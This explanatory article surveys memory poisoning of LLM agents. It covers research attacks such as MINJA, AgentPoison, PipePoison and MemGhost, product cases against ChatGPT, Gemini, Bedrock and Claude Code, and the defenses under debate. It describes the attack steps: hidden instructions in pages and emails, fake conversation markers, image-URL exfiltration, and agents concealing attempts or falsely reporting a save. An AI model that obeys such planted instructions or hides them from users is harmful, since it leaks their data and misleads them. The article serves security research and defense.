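# Persistent agent memory as a reservoir for injected instructions, and the defenses against it

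## How agents remember, and how an injected instruction comes back

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model works through a task by calling tools that let it search the web, read and send email, edit files and run commands. Many agents also have long-term memory, meaning anything they store in one session and can read in a later one. In a memory poisoning attack, an outsider leaves text where the agent will come across it, and the agent saves some of that text as a memory. The saved text then changes what the agent does in later sessions, even if the original web page, email or message no longer exists. Researchers have carried out this attack on experimental agents and commercial products, and they disagree about the remedy.

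### Why memory lies outside the model

Training fixes a language model's parameters, and ordinary use does not change them. The model's only other source of information is its context window, the text available to it while it produces its next output. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and any tool results. Its size is limited, and each session starts with a new one. The model in OpenClaw, an autonomous assistant, remembers only what the software saves to disk, and there is "no hidden state", according to the *Memory overview* in its documentation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a larger window improves recall within a session, but nothing automatically carries its contents into the next.

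Developers therefore build storage around the model, and each session becomes one turn of a cycle. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark of five open-source memory systems, write the cycle as two operations. Before session *t*, a retrieval operation ρ takes the memory left by the previous session and the user's new request, and selects some stored text:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

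The software places c_t in the fresh context window beside the request, and the agent does its work. Afterwards an update operation U turns the record of the session, τ_t, into new memory:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

The record τ_t includes what the user typed and the pages, messages and files that the tools returned, so text written by strangers also goes into U.

The memory writer is the part of the system that decides what to keep. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds. In ChatGPT, the assistant's own model saves a memory by calling a tool. With Mem0, a widely used memory package, a separate program reads the conversation and selects what to save. That program runs on its own schedule, so hostile text is already in the conversation by the time the program starts.

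### The main designs

The simplest memory is a buffer of recent history. The software appends each new session and, once the buffer is full, cuts the oldest text. An injected instruction drops out the same way, unless something keeps copying it into newer text.

A retrieval store is a searchable collection from which the software copies the entries most similar to the current request into the context window. Typically, the software converts each entry and the request into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then ranks the entries by the cosine of the angle between each entry's embedding and the request's, and copies the top few. The collection can grow very large because only a few entries enter the context window at a time. Entries take different forms in different systems. Among the systems in MemoryDojo, Mem0 keeps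 extracted facts, A-MEM keeps linked notes, and Graphiti keeps a graph of entities and the relations between them.

Consumer assistants often keep a list of saved facts about the user. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives a name, a favorite color and dietary preferences as examples, and recommends saved memories for anything the user always wants ChatGPT to keep in mind. A separate setting lets ChatGPT draw on past chats, though it does not retain every detail. Pulipaka and colleagues model ChatGPT's saved memories as a design in which every stored item enters the context window.

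Startup files work similarly. The software loads them into the context window at every session or scheduled turn, without a search. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and the agent keeps its own notes, indexed in MEMORY.md. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of that index, whichever is less, at the start of every conversation. It keeps longer notes in separate files and opens them when needed. OpenClaw also loads a MEMORY.md at the start of a session, unless its records mark the file as untrusted, but it leaves most of its daily notes to be found by search. A background process called dreaming then promotes material from the daily notes into MEMORY.md, based partly on how often searches have returned it. Real products mix the designs, so an entry can start in a searchable store and end up in a file that loads every time.

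### One planted line, two sessions

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in content that an agent reads for its user, such as a web page or an email. It works because language models cannot reliably separate instructions from people they should obey from the data they are supposed to process; both arrive as text in the same context window. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), which likens these attacks to malware that advances in stages, contrasts indirect injection with direct injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the model. In an indirect attack that person is the victim, and a single poisoned page can reach everyone whose agent fetches it. However, an agent without long-term memory loses the injected instruction when the session ends.

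*Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of stored instructions that renew themselves, gives the example of a company whose agent handles support tickets. The agent searches the web for troubleshooting steps, reads a few pages, and stores a short "what worked" note so that it can solve the next such ticket faster. An attacker publishes a page that looks like an ordinary troubleshooting guide but contains a hidden line addressed to agents. The agent reads the page while working on one employee's ticket, and its memory writer saves part of the hidden line as a step in the procedure. Nothing need look wrong at this point, since the employee may well get a working fix.

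Days later, another employee opens an unrelated ticket. The agent reads its notes to save time, which brings the planted line back into the context window. The agent follows it and copies parts of the new ticket, which may include passwords, internal links or customer data, into a request to an outside address. The second employee never visited the attacker's page, and the attacker did nothing after publishing it.

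The line was also a stranger's text on a web page in the first session, but by the second it has become the agent's own record of a method that worked. Laundering is this loss of an untrusted origin when an agent rewrites outside content in its own words. A filter that checks incoming web pages misses the line in the second session because the agent reads it from memory.

The damage can also repeat. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an email that falsely claims the user wants copies of outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one that stores the supposed preference may apply it to every invoice from then on.

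### Write, retrieve, use

A poisoned entry is a stored item that an attacker caused the system to write and that steers later behavior. To do any harm it has to pass three stages. The memory writer must store it (write), the software must bring it back into a later context window (retrieve), and the model must act on it (use). Pulipaka and colleagues give each stage an indicator that equals 1 if the entry passes and 0 if it fails, and count an attack as successful only when the product of the three is 1. Averaged over many attempts, this becomes

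P(success) = P(write) × P(retrieve | written) × P(use | retrieved)

where the bar means "given that". Suppose the writer stores the entry in 90% of attempts, a later session retrieves a stored entry 70% of the time, and the model acts on a retrieved entry 60% of the time. The end-to-end rate is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.38. The multiplication holds only if each rate counts just the cases that survived the stage before.

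The success rate of a single stage can be a badly misleading measure of the whole attack. Pulipaka and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the poisoned entries placed before it when the later task was related to the entry and involved taking actions. But when a separate memory manager did the writing, only 5.5% of attempts to plant such an entry succeeded. The retrieval rate was 94%, and the three rates multiply to about 3%. DeepSeek V4-Pro's rates were 82.5% for acting on the entry, 95% for writing it and 80% for retrieving it, which multiply to about 63%. The two models differ far more in how often the entry gets written than in how often they act on it once it is in view.

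This is why attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behavior occurs, needs careful reading. Each study defines it separately, and some figures cover the whole chain while others start from an entry already in memory. In MemoryDojo, the retrieval rate counts every task after the poisoning, including tasks in runs where nothing was stored, so it already accounts for the write stage. Multiplying it by the rate at which the agent acts on a retrieved entry therefore gives the success rate for the whole chain. For A-MEM, these two rates were 89.8% and 23.4%, and the attacker's behavior appeared in 21% of later tasks.

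The formula covers one later session, but a stored entry may have many chances to take effect. With the illustrative numbers, an entry already in memory has a 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 chance of taking effect in any given session. Over five independent sessions, the chance that it takes effect at least once would be 1 − 0.58⁵, or about 0.93. Multiplying by the 0.9 chance that the entry is written in the first place gives 0.84. Real sessions are not independent, since an entry that suits one request will often suit the next. Still, the attacker needs the write to succeed only once. In the A-MEM runs, the attacker's behavior appeared in 21% of later tasks, and 46% of runs showed it at least once.

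### Two kinds of persistence

How a stored instruction comes back depends on the design of the memory that holds it. Brodt and colleagues call persistence retrieval-dependent when the instruction lies dormant until a search retrieves it as relevant, so it returns with some probability. Their examples are outside documents such as emails and calendar invitations. They call persistence retrieval-independent when the application adds the stored text to every interaction, which guarantees its return, as with the built-in memories of ChatGPT and Gemini. But an agent's own long-term memory can also be a retrieval store, as it is with Mem0, so how the text returns is a better guide to the kind of persistence than where it is stored.

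When an agent retrieves memories on demand, whether an injected instruction comes back depends heavily on the topic of the later request. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues that involved agent actions, the memory manager retrieved the poisoned entry for 94 to 98% of related requests and for 13 to 18% of unrelated ones. Retrieval also depends on how the text is stored. Graphiti kept some version of the planted text in 98% of the MemoryDojo runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the system had stored the text word for word, but its search returned facts that didn't include it.

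For always-loaded memory, the retrieve rate is 1, so the illustrative product rises from 0.38 to 0.9 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.54. The model may still ignore the entry even though it always loads. The entry also has to reach the part of memory that always loads, and stay there. Once a line moves past the 200-line limit of Claude Code's MEMORY.md, for example, it no longer loads at startup.

In Letta, which keeps a small core memory always in context, an injected instruction can persist for many sessions, but this seems to depend on what the memory already holds. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, Yang and colleagues saw the attack fade with distance from the poisoning in the other four MemoryDojo systems, while in Letta it held at around 15% of tasks. In shorter sequences, the attacker's behavior appeared in 15.3% of Letta's later tasks and 16.7% of its runs. The similarity of these figures suggests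 that the attack took hold in a few runs, recurred through most of their tasks, and was absent from the other runs. When the researchers filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the poisoning, Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and the attack succeeded in no later task. They tentatively suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory.

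### The reservoir

In epidemiology, a reservoir is a population in which a pathogen survives between outbreaks. Here the word means a memory store in which a poisoned entry survives while the running agent behaves normally. Reinfection happens when a stored instruction returns to the context window of an agent whose current session was clean.

Ending a session clears the context window, including its copy of the injected instruction, so the misbehavior stops. But the memory store has its own deletion rules, and the next session reads from it again. OpenAI warns ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory created from it. Removing the information for good requires deleting the saved memory, the chat, and any other source that holds it, such as a file or a connected app. Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files until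 the user or the agent edits or deletes them. A memory entry can therefore remain after the transcript that would have shown where it came from has been deleted.

Researchers and vendors disagree about how to deal with such a store. Some think the risk is limited and that better models will contain it by refusing to save planted instructions or act on them. Others rely on inspecting entries, both as they arrive and through memory audits, which search stored entries for those that are poisoned or that caused a harmful act. A third group doubts that an entry's wording reveals enough, and would limit what the entry may do based on its origin. This requires a provenance tag, a record attached to the entry that shows where its content came from and how the agent derived it. Supporters of write restrictions want rules on who or what may add or change stored entries, in what form and with whose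 approval. Another proposal is expiry, which automatically removes an entry or ends its influence after a set time. Several of these defenses can work together, and Lin and colleagues include write authorization, visible provenance and verified forgetting in one set of requirements. Much of the dispute is therefore over which defenses can be relied on when the others fail.

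## How researchers have poisoned agent memory

In the earliest experiments, the attacker could write directly to the agent's memory store. Outsiders rarely have that access, so the results were of little use for judging the danger to an ordinary user. In later experiments, the attacker only had to talk to the agent, and in the most recent ones, the attacker only has to publish something that an agent will read for its user. Each of these changes increased the number of people who could carry out the attack.

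### Attackers who can write to the store

Work on poisoned data stores began with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software retrieves passages from a document collection and gives them to a language model before the model answers. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Zou, Geng and colleagues planted documents in the collection to make the model give a chosen wrong answer to a chosen question. Each planted document had to rank among the passages most similar to the question, and its content had to lead the model to the attacker's answer. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) write in *MemPoison*, a later study of attacks on agent memory, that a small number of documents can be enough to take over the output.

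An attacker can plan for the ranking because similarity depends only on the texts and the embedding model. Let e(m) be the embedding of a planted text m, and let q₁, …, qₙ be the questions the attacker expects. From a set C of wordings that all keep the intended meaning, the attacker picks the one with the highest average similarity:

m* = argmax_{m ∈ C} (1/n) Σᵢ cos(e(m), e(qᵢ))

Pulipaka and colleagues used this version in *Hidden in Memory*. For each false memory, a language model proposed up to 100 paraphrases, and a second model rejected any that changed the meaning. The researchers scored the paraphrases with one company's embedding model and tested similarity search with a different company's model.

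*AgentPoison* (2024), by Chen, Xiang and colleagues, extended the approach to agents and added a trigger, a short string that activates the planted entries. The attacker chooses the string so that requests containing it cluster near the planted entries in the embedding space, away from ordinary requests. The agent works normally until a request contains the trigger. A driving agent might then stop abruptly in normal traffic.

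Both attacks start with the attacker's exact text already in the store, so the write rate is assumed to be 1. Wang and colleagues call direct database access impractical for an outsider who can reach the agent only through conversation. They add that real memory writers discard much of what they process and rewrite the rest.

### Attackers who can only talk to the agent

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the need for write access to the agent's memory. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker is another user of the agent. MINJA targets agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it, then look up similar past questions to use as worked examples.

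Suppose a hospital's agent answers questions about patient records, and an attacker wants questions about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and appends a hint, a short series of reasoning steps that leads toward B. The agent follows the hint and writes out the connecting steps itself, and the system saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with less and less of the hint. Eventually the saved record contains only an ordinary question about A and the agent's own reasoning leading to B. When a doctor later asks about A, the search returns these records because the questions are similar, and the agent imitates the reasoning in them.

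MINJA's reported rates are above 95% for injection and above 70% for attack success. Wang and colleagues object that attacks of this kind often assume the system saves every exchange, which would make the high injection rate less surprising. They also point out that MINJA needs separate poisoned text for each question it targets, which limits its effect on questions the attacker didn't foresee.

The attacker and the victim must also share a memory store. Many personal assistants keep each user's memories separate, and a later study of health-record agents questions whether MINJA's conditions hold in practice. But Wang and colleagues cite a shared store in Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for the workplace chat service Slack. One agent serves everyone in a channel and builds up context from their messages. Any member of the channel, or anyone who has taken over a member's account, could feed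 text into that context.

### Attackers who only publish content

*Hidden in Memory* (May 2026) studies an attacker who takes no part in the user's conversation with the assistant or in any later session. The attacker controls part of a document, web page, email or code repository that the user gives to the assistant, but cannot see or change the model, its instructions or its stored memories. The attacker tries to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a brand or a standing wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address.

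Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find one reusable template that can carry any false memory and fit into any document. One model proposed wordings, a stand-in assistant processed documents that contained them, and a critic explained the failures to help improve the next attempt. About 200 iterations produced 30 candidates, which the researchers narrowed to one through trials on two Claude models. The search used none of the six models in the final tests, but it did use earlier versions of two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6.

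Each of the 700 test cases paired a document with a goal. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, court cases, emails and code. In 500 cases, the goal concerned behavior, and the false memory described a preference, a belief or a personal detail such as a debt or an illness. In the other 200, the goal was an agent action, such as sending data to an outside server, loosening a security setting or spreading the attacker's links to other people.

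The researchers ran every pair once with the assistant writing its own memories (the tool regime) and once with a separate manager, modeled on Mem0, writing them (the external regime). The manager receives only the user's question and the assistant's answer, not the document, so it can save something from the planted text only if that text influenced the answer. A language model judged each result and counted a success only if a saved memory carried the attacker's meaning. The percentages below are the resulting storage rates, with no added defense.

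| Model | Behavior, tool | Behavior, external | Agent action, tool | Agent action, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 80.4 | 97.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 75.0 | 91.5 | 46.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 13.6 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 78.8 | 81.0 | 65.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 86.4 | 88.5 | 82.5 |

These rates depend heavily on the quality of the attack. The researchers also tried an older technique that hides the false memory in a made-up user review. With behavior goals in the tool regime, it succeeded in 79% of attempts on DeepSeek V4-Pro but only 4.2% on GPT-5.5. The new template succeeded almost every time on GPT-5.5, so testing with the older technique alone would have made that model look safe. Results from the new template may also understate the risk from agent actions, because the researchers developed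 it using only behavior goals.

The template works by openly asking the agent to save a false fact. In a separate test of 20 phrasings, direct requests to save something succeeded in about 96% of trials on Kimi K2.6, 98% on GPT-5.4 and 24% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Hints that only mentioned the false fact succeeded in 3%, 8% and 0% of trials, respectively. Because the attack needs a direct request, a filter can look for one, at least before the memory writer rewrites it.

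The storage rate also depends on which model serves as the external manager. The researchers ran the same conversations, from 70 documents, through five managers. Pooled across the six assistants, the storage rate ranged from 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The main experiments used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so the external columns in the table are at the high end of what such a design would produce. The managers with lower rates often saved nothing in borderline cases.

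Even in the tool regime, the rates depend on the product design as well as the model. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each company's assistant, including its instructions, memory tool and way of presenting uploaded documents, and then swapped these setups between models. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 97% of cases in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style setup and 1% in the Gemini-style setup. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 36% of cases in its own setup and 77% in the GPT-style one. In the GPT-style setup, it still saved fewer of the agent-action memories than GPT-5.5 did, 56% compared with 94%. The researchers based the setups partly on leaked instructions, so the real products may behave differently.

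Claude Sonnet 4.6 openly refused in 61% of the agent-action attempts that produced no memory in the tool regime, often telling the user that the document contained a suspicious instruction. The other models usually answered the question and ignored the planted text without comment, so their users would not have learned that anyone had tried to poison the memory.

Pulipaka and colleagues count only 15 successful injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the 200-pair agent-action set. The 6.5% in the table corresponds to 13, while the higher count matches results that count an injection as successful if any of several versions of the attack worked. Either number is too small to show reliably what the model later does with the injected memories, so the researchers tested the later stages separately, with the same number of entries for every model.

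### From a stored entry to later behavior

The later tests used memories that the researchers got by asking each model directly to save the false memory, not the ones that the attacks had planted. The researchers kept the model's own wording or, if it refused, used the wording of a model that had complied. Even when asked directly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 56.5% of the agent-action memories. The design makes the samples comparable, but it also means that models were tested on some memories they would not have written themselves.

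Half of these 400 memories were about behavior and half were about agent actions. For behavior, the later session was a conversation of three to six turns. For agent actions, it was a task in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw. Half of the later requests had a topic related to the memory.

The retrieval method made a large difference when the request was unrelated to the memories. The researchers' main method gave all the memories to a separate model, which picked the relevant ones. That model returned the false behavior memories for 90 to 95% of related requests and 3 to 8% of unrelated ones, and it was selective with agent-action memories too. The researchers also tried a similarity search over 40 to 60 memories that always returned the closest five or 15. With five results, the search found the behavior memories for only 3 to 6% of unrelated requests, but it found the agent-action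 memories for 98 to 99%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the agent-action memories, which resembles the requests people make of agents. A similarity search without a cutoff can therefore bring a poisoned instruction into unrelated tasks.

When the false behavior memory was in the model's context and the request was related to it, the memory influenced from 42% of conversations (GPT-5.4) to 85% (DeepSeek V4-Pro). When the request was unrelated, it influenced 0 to 6%. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the gap to how well the memory fits the task. A made-up health condition looks like useful background when the user asks for meal ideas, so the model can act on it while still appearing to help.

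The study's best-known figure for agent actions is 60 to 89%, but it describes that range inconsistently. The abstract gives it as the share of successful retrievals that led to the attacker's action, while the introduction gives it as the rate at which agents retrieve planted memories. In the conference abstract, Pulipaka and colleagues give it as a share of successful injections. The results support the first description. When the memory was already in the context window and the task was related to it, agents performed or attempted the attacker's action 60 to 89% of the time. Retrieval rates for the same tasks were higher. Across related and unrelated tasks together, agents acted on the memory in 33 to 53% of trials, depending on the model.

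The figures for the whole attack come from a separate analysis in which the researchers followed the planted memories through all three stages. It covers five of the six models, with 100 pairs for each type of goal and request. With behavior goals and related requests, the percentages were:

| Model | Written | Retrieved, if written | Used, if retrieved | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 45.6 | 41.0 |
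| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0 | 87.5 | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 96.7 | 83.1 | 73.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 99.0 | 94.9 | 73.4 | 69.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the hardest model to plant a false memory in, but the full attack succeeded more often on it than on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 saved nearly every false memory, but fewer than half of them affected its answers.

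For agent actions, the whole-chain rate on related requests was 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 60% to 66% for the other four models. All three memories that entered Claude Sonnet 4.6's store caused the attacker's action, but three cases are too few to give a rate. On unrelated requests, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time for behavior and 5% for agent actions. The maximum for agent actions rises to 11% if every memory is always in the context window, and to an estimated 27.5% with similarity search.

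The type of harm also affects where an attack is likely to fail. In the tool regime, memories that would leak data entered the store less often than memories that would sabotage work or hijack a system. But once a data-leaking memory was in context, all six models acted on it more often than on any other type, from 44% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that agents have trouble distinguishing data leaks from ordinary work with files and tools. If so, it would be risky to rely on the agent to catch harmful memories at the use stage after the memory writer has let them through.

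To check whether these results held outside the simulation, the researchers repeated 25 attacks per system on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked on the same model in the simulation, so these figures measure how often such attacks also work on the websites, not how often an average attack would. Gemini sometimes reported saving a memory that never appeared in the user's list.

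### Attacks on unfamiliar systems

Someone who publishes a poisoned page cannot know which agents will read it, or how those agents store and search their memories. Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, studied how well one text can work across different systems. They first tested four existing attacks, including the one from *Hidden in Memory*, on four open-source memory systems.

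In those tests, changes that helped the attack at one stage often weakened it at another. When the researchers adjusted the text to make it easier to retrieve, the average write rate fell from 59.4% to 47.3%, because the malicious part became less likely to survive. The search found the original text in 93.1% of cases when the researchers put it straight into the store, but in only 77.9% after the memory writer had processed it. The earlier attacks were less effective than they could have been because they treated the stages as separate problems.

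Zang and colleagues then built PipePoison, which improves the text against the whole chain at once. The attacker runs several agents locally, with different memory systems and models, and fills their stores with harmless memories on the expected topic. The software tests each draft on all of these agents, measures whether the malicious content is written, retrieved and used, and aims the next revision at the stage where the attack is failing. It gives more weight to results that are consistent across the local systems, to avoid fitting the text too closely to one of them. The attacker never sends anything to the victim's system.

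The researchers counted an attack as successful if the stored text changed the agent's eventual answer or action. Across 12 combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems, PipePoison's success rate was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier attack when the attacker had prepared for the system being attacked. On systems not used in the preparation, it was 16 points higher. With each of eight defenses in place, PipePoison succeeded in 41 to 66% of attempts.

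Selecting what to store does not by itself prevent memory poisoning. Wang and colleagues reached success rates of up to 95% against systems that extract and rewrite what they store. But MemPoison and PipePoison both still require the attacker to anticipate something about the later session. In MemPoison, the victim's request or the material the agent is reading must contain the trigger. PipePoison requires the attacker to anticipate only the general topic of the request, such as financial advice, and to place the text where agents working on that topic are likely to find it.

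## Poisoned memory in products people use

OpenAI introduced memory in ChatGPT in February 2024 and extended it to free and paid accounts by early September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). By then a researcher had shown the company how a website could write to ChatGPT's memory. Other researchers have since poisoned the memories of agents built on several companies' products. They attacked their own accounts and test systems, so their results show what an attacker could do to a customer but give little indication of how often anyone has done it. The main evidence that anyone has tried this on strangers is a 2026 Microsoft report of businesses doing so to promote themselves.

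### ChatGPT

Security researcher Johann Rehberger told OpenAI in May 2024 that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed his report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In June he sent a demonstration that used a false memory to steal the user's conversations. He called the attack SpAIware and described it on his blog, Embrace The Red, in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

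The user only had to open an untrusted web page or document with ChatGPT. Instructions in it made ChatGPT call its memory tool and save an order to send all future messages and replies to the attacker. ChatGPT loaded that entry into every new conversation and then added an image to its answers. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the text of the conversation, so the app sent the attacker that text when it requested the image. The user saw an ordinary chat because the image was invisible.

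Rehberger first reported the image route to OpenAI in April 2023. In December 2023 OpenAI introduced a check on whether an address was safe to display, but only the web version of ChatGPT used it properly. The macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 with the old weakness. OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, and Rehberger presented the attack publicly later that month.

The fix closed the route used to send data out, although Rehberger noted that the address check still let some information leak. He stressed that a website or document could still write anything into ChatGPT's memory, and a false memory can skew the assistant's advice without an image or an outside server. The security company Radware later showed the danger of such writes with its *ZombieAgent* demonstration, in which a user shared a file with ChatGPT and instructions in the file went into memory. From then on, ChatGPT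 carried out the attacker's task of leaking sensitive data before it answered each question.

### Gemini

Google's defense at the write stage is that Gemini generally doesn't call sensitive tools, including its memory tool, while processing untrusted content. In late 2024, Rehberger got around this by delaying the write until the user's next message, as he explained in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (Embrace The Red, February 2025).

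Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Hidden instructions in the document made Gemini end the summary with an order to save certain facts about the user if the user replied "yes", "sure" or "no". Gemini then offered to share more about Einstein. When Rehberger answered "yes", Gemini treated the save as something he had requested. Among other things, it stored a nickname for him, that he was 102 years old and that he believed the earth is flat. This information remained in Gemini's memory in later sessions.

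An attentive user could have noticed the attack, because the conditional instruction appeared in the summary and Gemini displays a notice linking to the saved information whenever it stores a memory. Google rated both the likelihood and impact of the problem as low. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant, and that longer answers would make such an instruction harder to spot. Google left open whether the product team would fix the problem, and Rehberger reported no fix.

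He had reported the underlying trick more than a year earlier, after the tests he describes in Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*. Techzine reports that Google responded to those earlier attacks by restricting the links Gemini could display. Since attackers then had no known way to get data out, the company did nothing further about delayed tool calls. Google and OpenAI made much the same choice, which left both assistants open to false memories that do their damage inside the conversation. The Gemini case is also a problem for defenses that rely on user approval, since the user said yes to a different question.

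### Amazon Bedrock Agents

Companies use Amazon's Bedrock Agents service to build their own agents. At the end of each session, a language model summarizes the conversation, and the software inserts that summary into the agent's instructions in later sessions. Developers can keep summaries for up to 365 days. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much* describes a test in which researchers at Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, attacked the summarizer in October 2025.

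Researchers built a travel assistant that could book trips and read websites, and gave each user a separate memory. The attacker persuaded the victim to paste in a link to a page about national parks. The page contained invisible text that imitated the markers Bedrock places around a conversation. In the summarizer's input, these fake markers made the conversation appear to end partway through the page and the lines that followed look like instructions from the developer. Further down, a made-up exchange between user and assistant repeated those instructions, which made them more likely to appear in the summary.

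The assistant gave the victim a normal answer about parks. The planted text was unrelated to the question and targeted a model that would run only after the session ended. In later sessions, the agent read the summary as part of its instructions and used its web tool to send the user's conversation history to the attacker's server.

Amazon's representatives welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate. They said that Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter with a setting for prompt attacks, protects against it effectively. The researchers had left Guardrails off and used Amazon's default summarization instructions, so their test is not evidence against that claim. It shows what can happen when a developer turns on memory and changes nothing else. Unit 42 says the weakness lies in how language models handle untrusted text, not in the Bedrock platform, and reports no change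 to the product.

### Claude Code

Cisco researchers devised MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code that uses ordinary malicious code, rather than an injected instruction, to write to memory.

The user downloads a code repository and asks Claude Code to set it up. Claude Code offers to install missing packages with npm, the standard package installer for JavaScript. The user approves and accepts a dialog about trusting the project. But npm lets a package run its own script during installation, and the attacker's script overwrites the MEMORY.md file of every project on the computer. It also changes a global setting so that a command runs before each user prompt and adds its output to the context window. The script then edits the user's command-line configuration so that Claude Code's automatic memory comes back on at every launch, even if the user has turned it off.

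The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every response with a certain phrase, and Claude Code complied each time. They then planted bad security advice, framed as a project requirement. When they asked where to store a secret key for an outside service, Claude Code recommended putting it in a source file that goes into the shared code, advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning. It also offered to create the files.

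In the version that Cisco tested, the part of MEMORY.md that loads at startup went into the system prompt, which holds the developer's foundational instructions to the model. Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told the researchers that it fully trusts the machine's user, and therefore any script that runs as that user, and deliberately lets both change settings and memories. It considers the user responsible for vetting the packages.

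In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, one of the Cisco researchers, says the attack has been disclosed and remediated. The fix applies at the use stage. Memory text no longer sits among the foundational instructions, so it should have less authority over the model. A malicious package can still edit the files, and Cisco reports no change to the setting that runs a command before each prompt. Anthropic's position is defensible on its own terms, since an attacker who can run code on someone's computer could steal the secret key directly. But memory lets the attack persist in a way people are unlikely to look for, so a developer who deletes the repository still has an assistant that gives bad advice in every other project.

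### One email to a personal agent

MemGhost requires much less of the victim. The attacker sends one email to a person whose agent reads their inbox, and learns nothing about what the agent did with it. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts the attack as successful only if the agent stores the false memory, says nothing that reveals the attempt, and later behaves differently because of that memory.

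Because the attacker gets only one try, the researchers trained a small language model to write the emails in advance, testing them on a stand-in for a personal agent with memory files and an inbox. A judging model scored each attempt on how well the false memory had entered the files and how little the agent's reply revealed. The storage score was cut to a fifth if the memory was stored where the agent would have to search for it, so the training favored files that load in every session. Once trained, the model could write an email for a new false memory in a single attempt.

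The researchers then ran 56 test cases on real agent software with a working mail server. Each inbox held one malicious email among harmless ones. In some runs the user asked the agent to check the mail (foreground), and in others the agent checked it on a schedule while the user was away. GPT-5.4 and the three cheaper models ran in OpenClaw, and the Claude models ran in an agent the researchers built with Anthropic's Claude Code software kit. The figures are percentages of all cases.

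| Model | Background, full success | Foreground, stored | Foreground, not revealed | Foreground, full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5 | 94.6 | 82.1 | 75.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 80.4 | 71.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 76.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 75.0 | 96.4 | 51.8 | 42.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6 | 98.2 | 21.4 | 21.4 |

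Five older, handwritten attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory but usually revealed the attack, because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers make attacks easier to hide when they train agents to work quietly and report briefly.

When the user's request also told the agent to list what it had checked and done, the attack's full success rate fell from 75% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most of the drop for GPT-5.4 came from the agent reporting what it had done. It still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases and later acted on it in 48.2%, so the user would have had to read the reply and delete the entry. This defense also depends on a user making a request, so it is not available when the agent checks the mail by itself.

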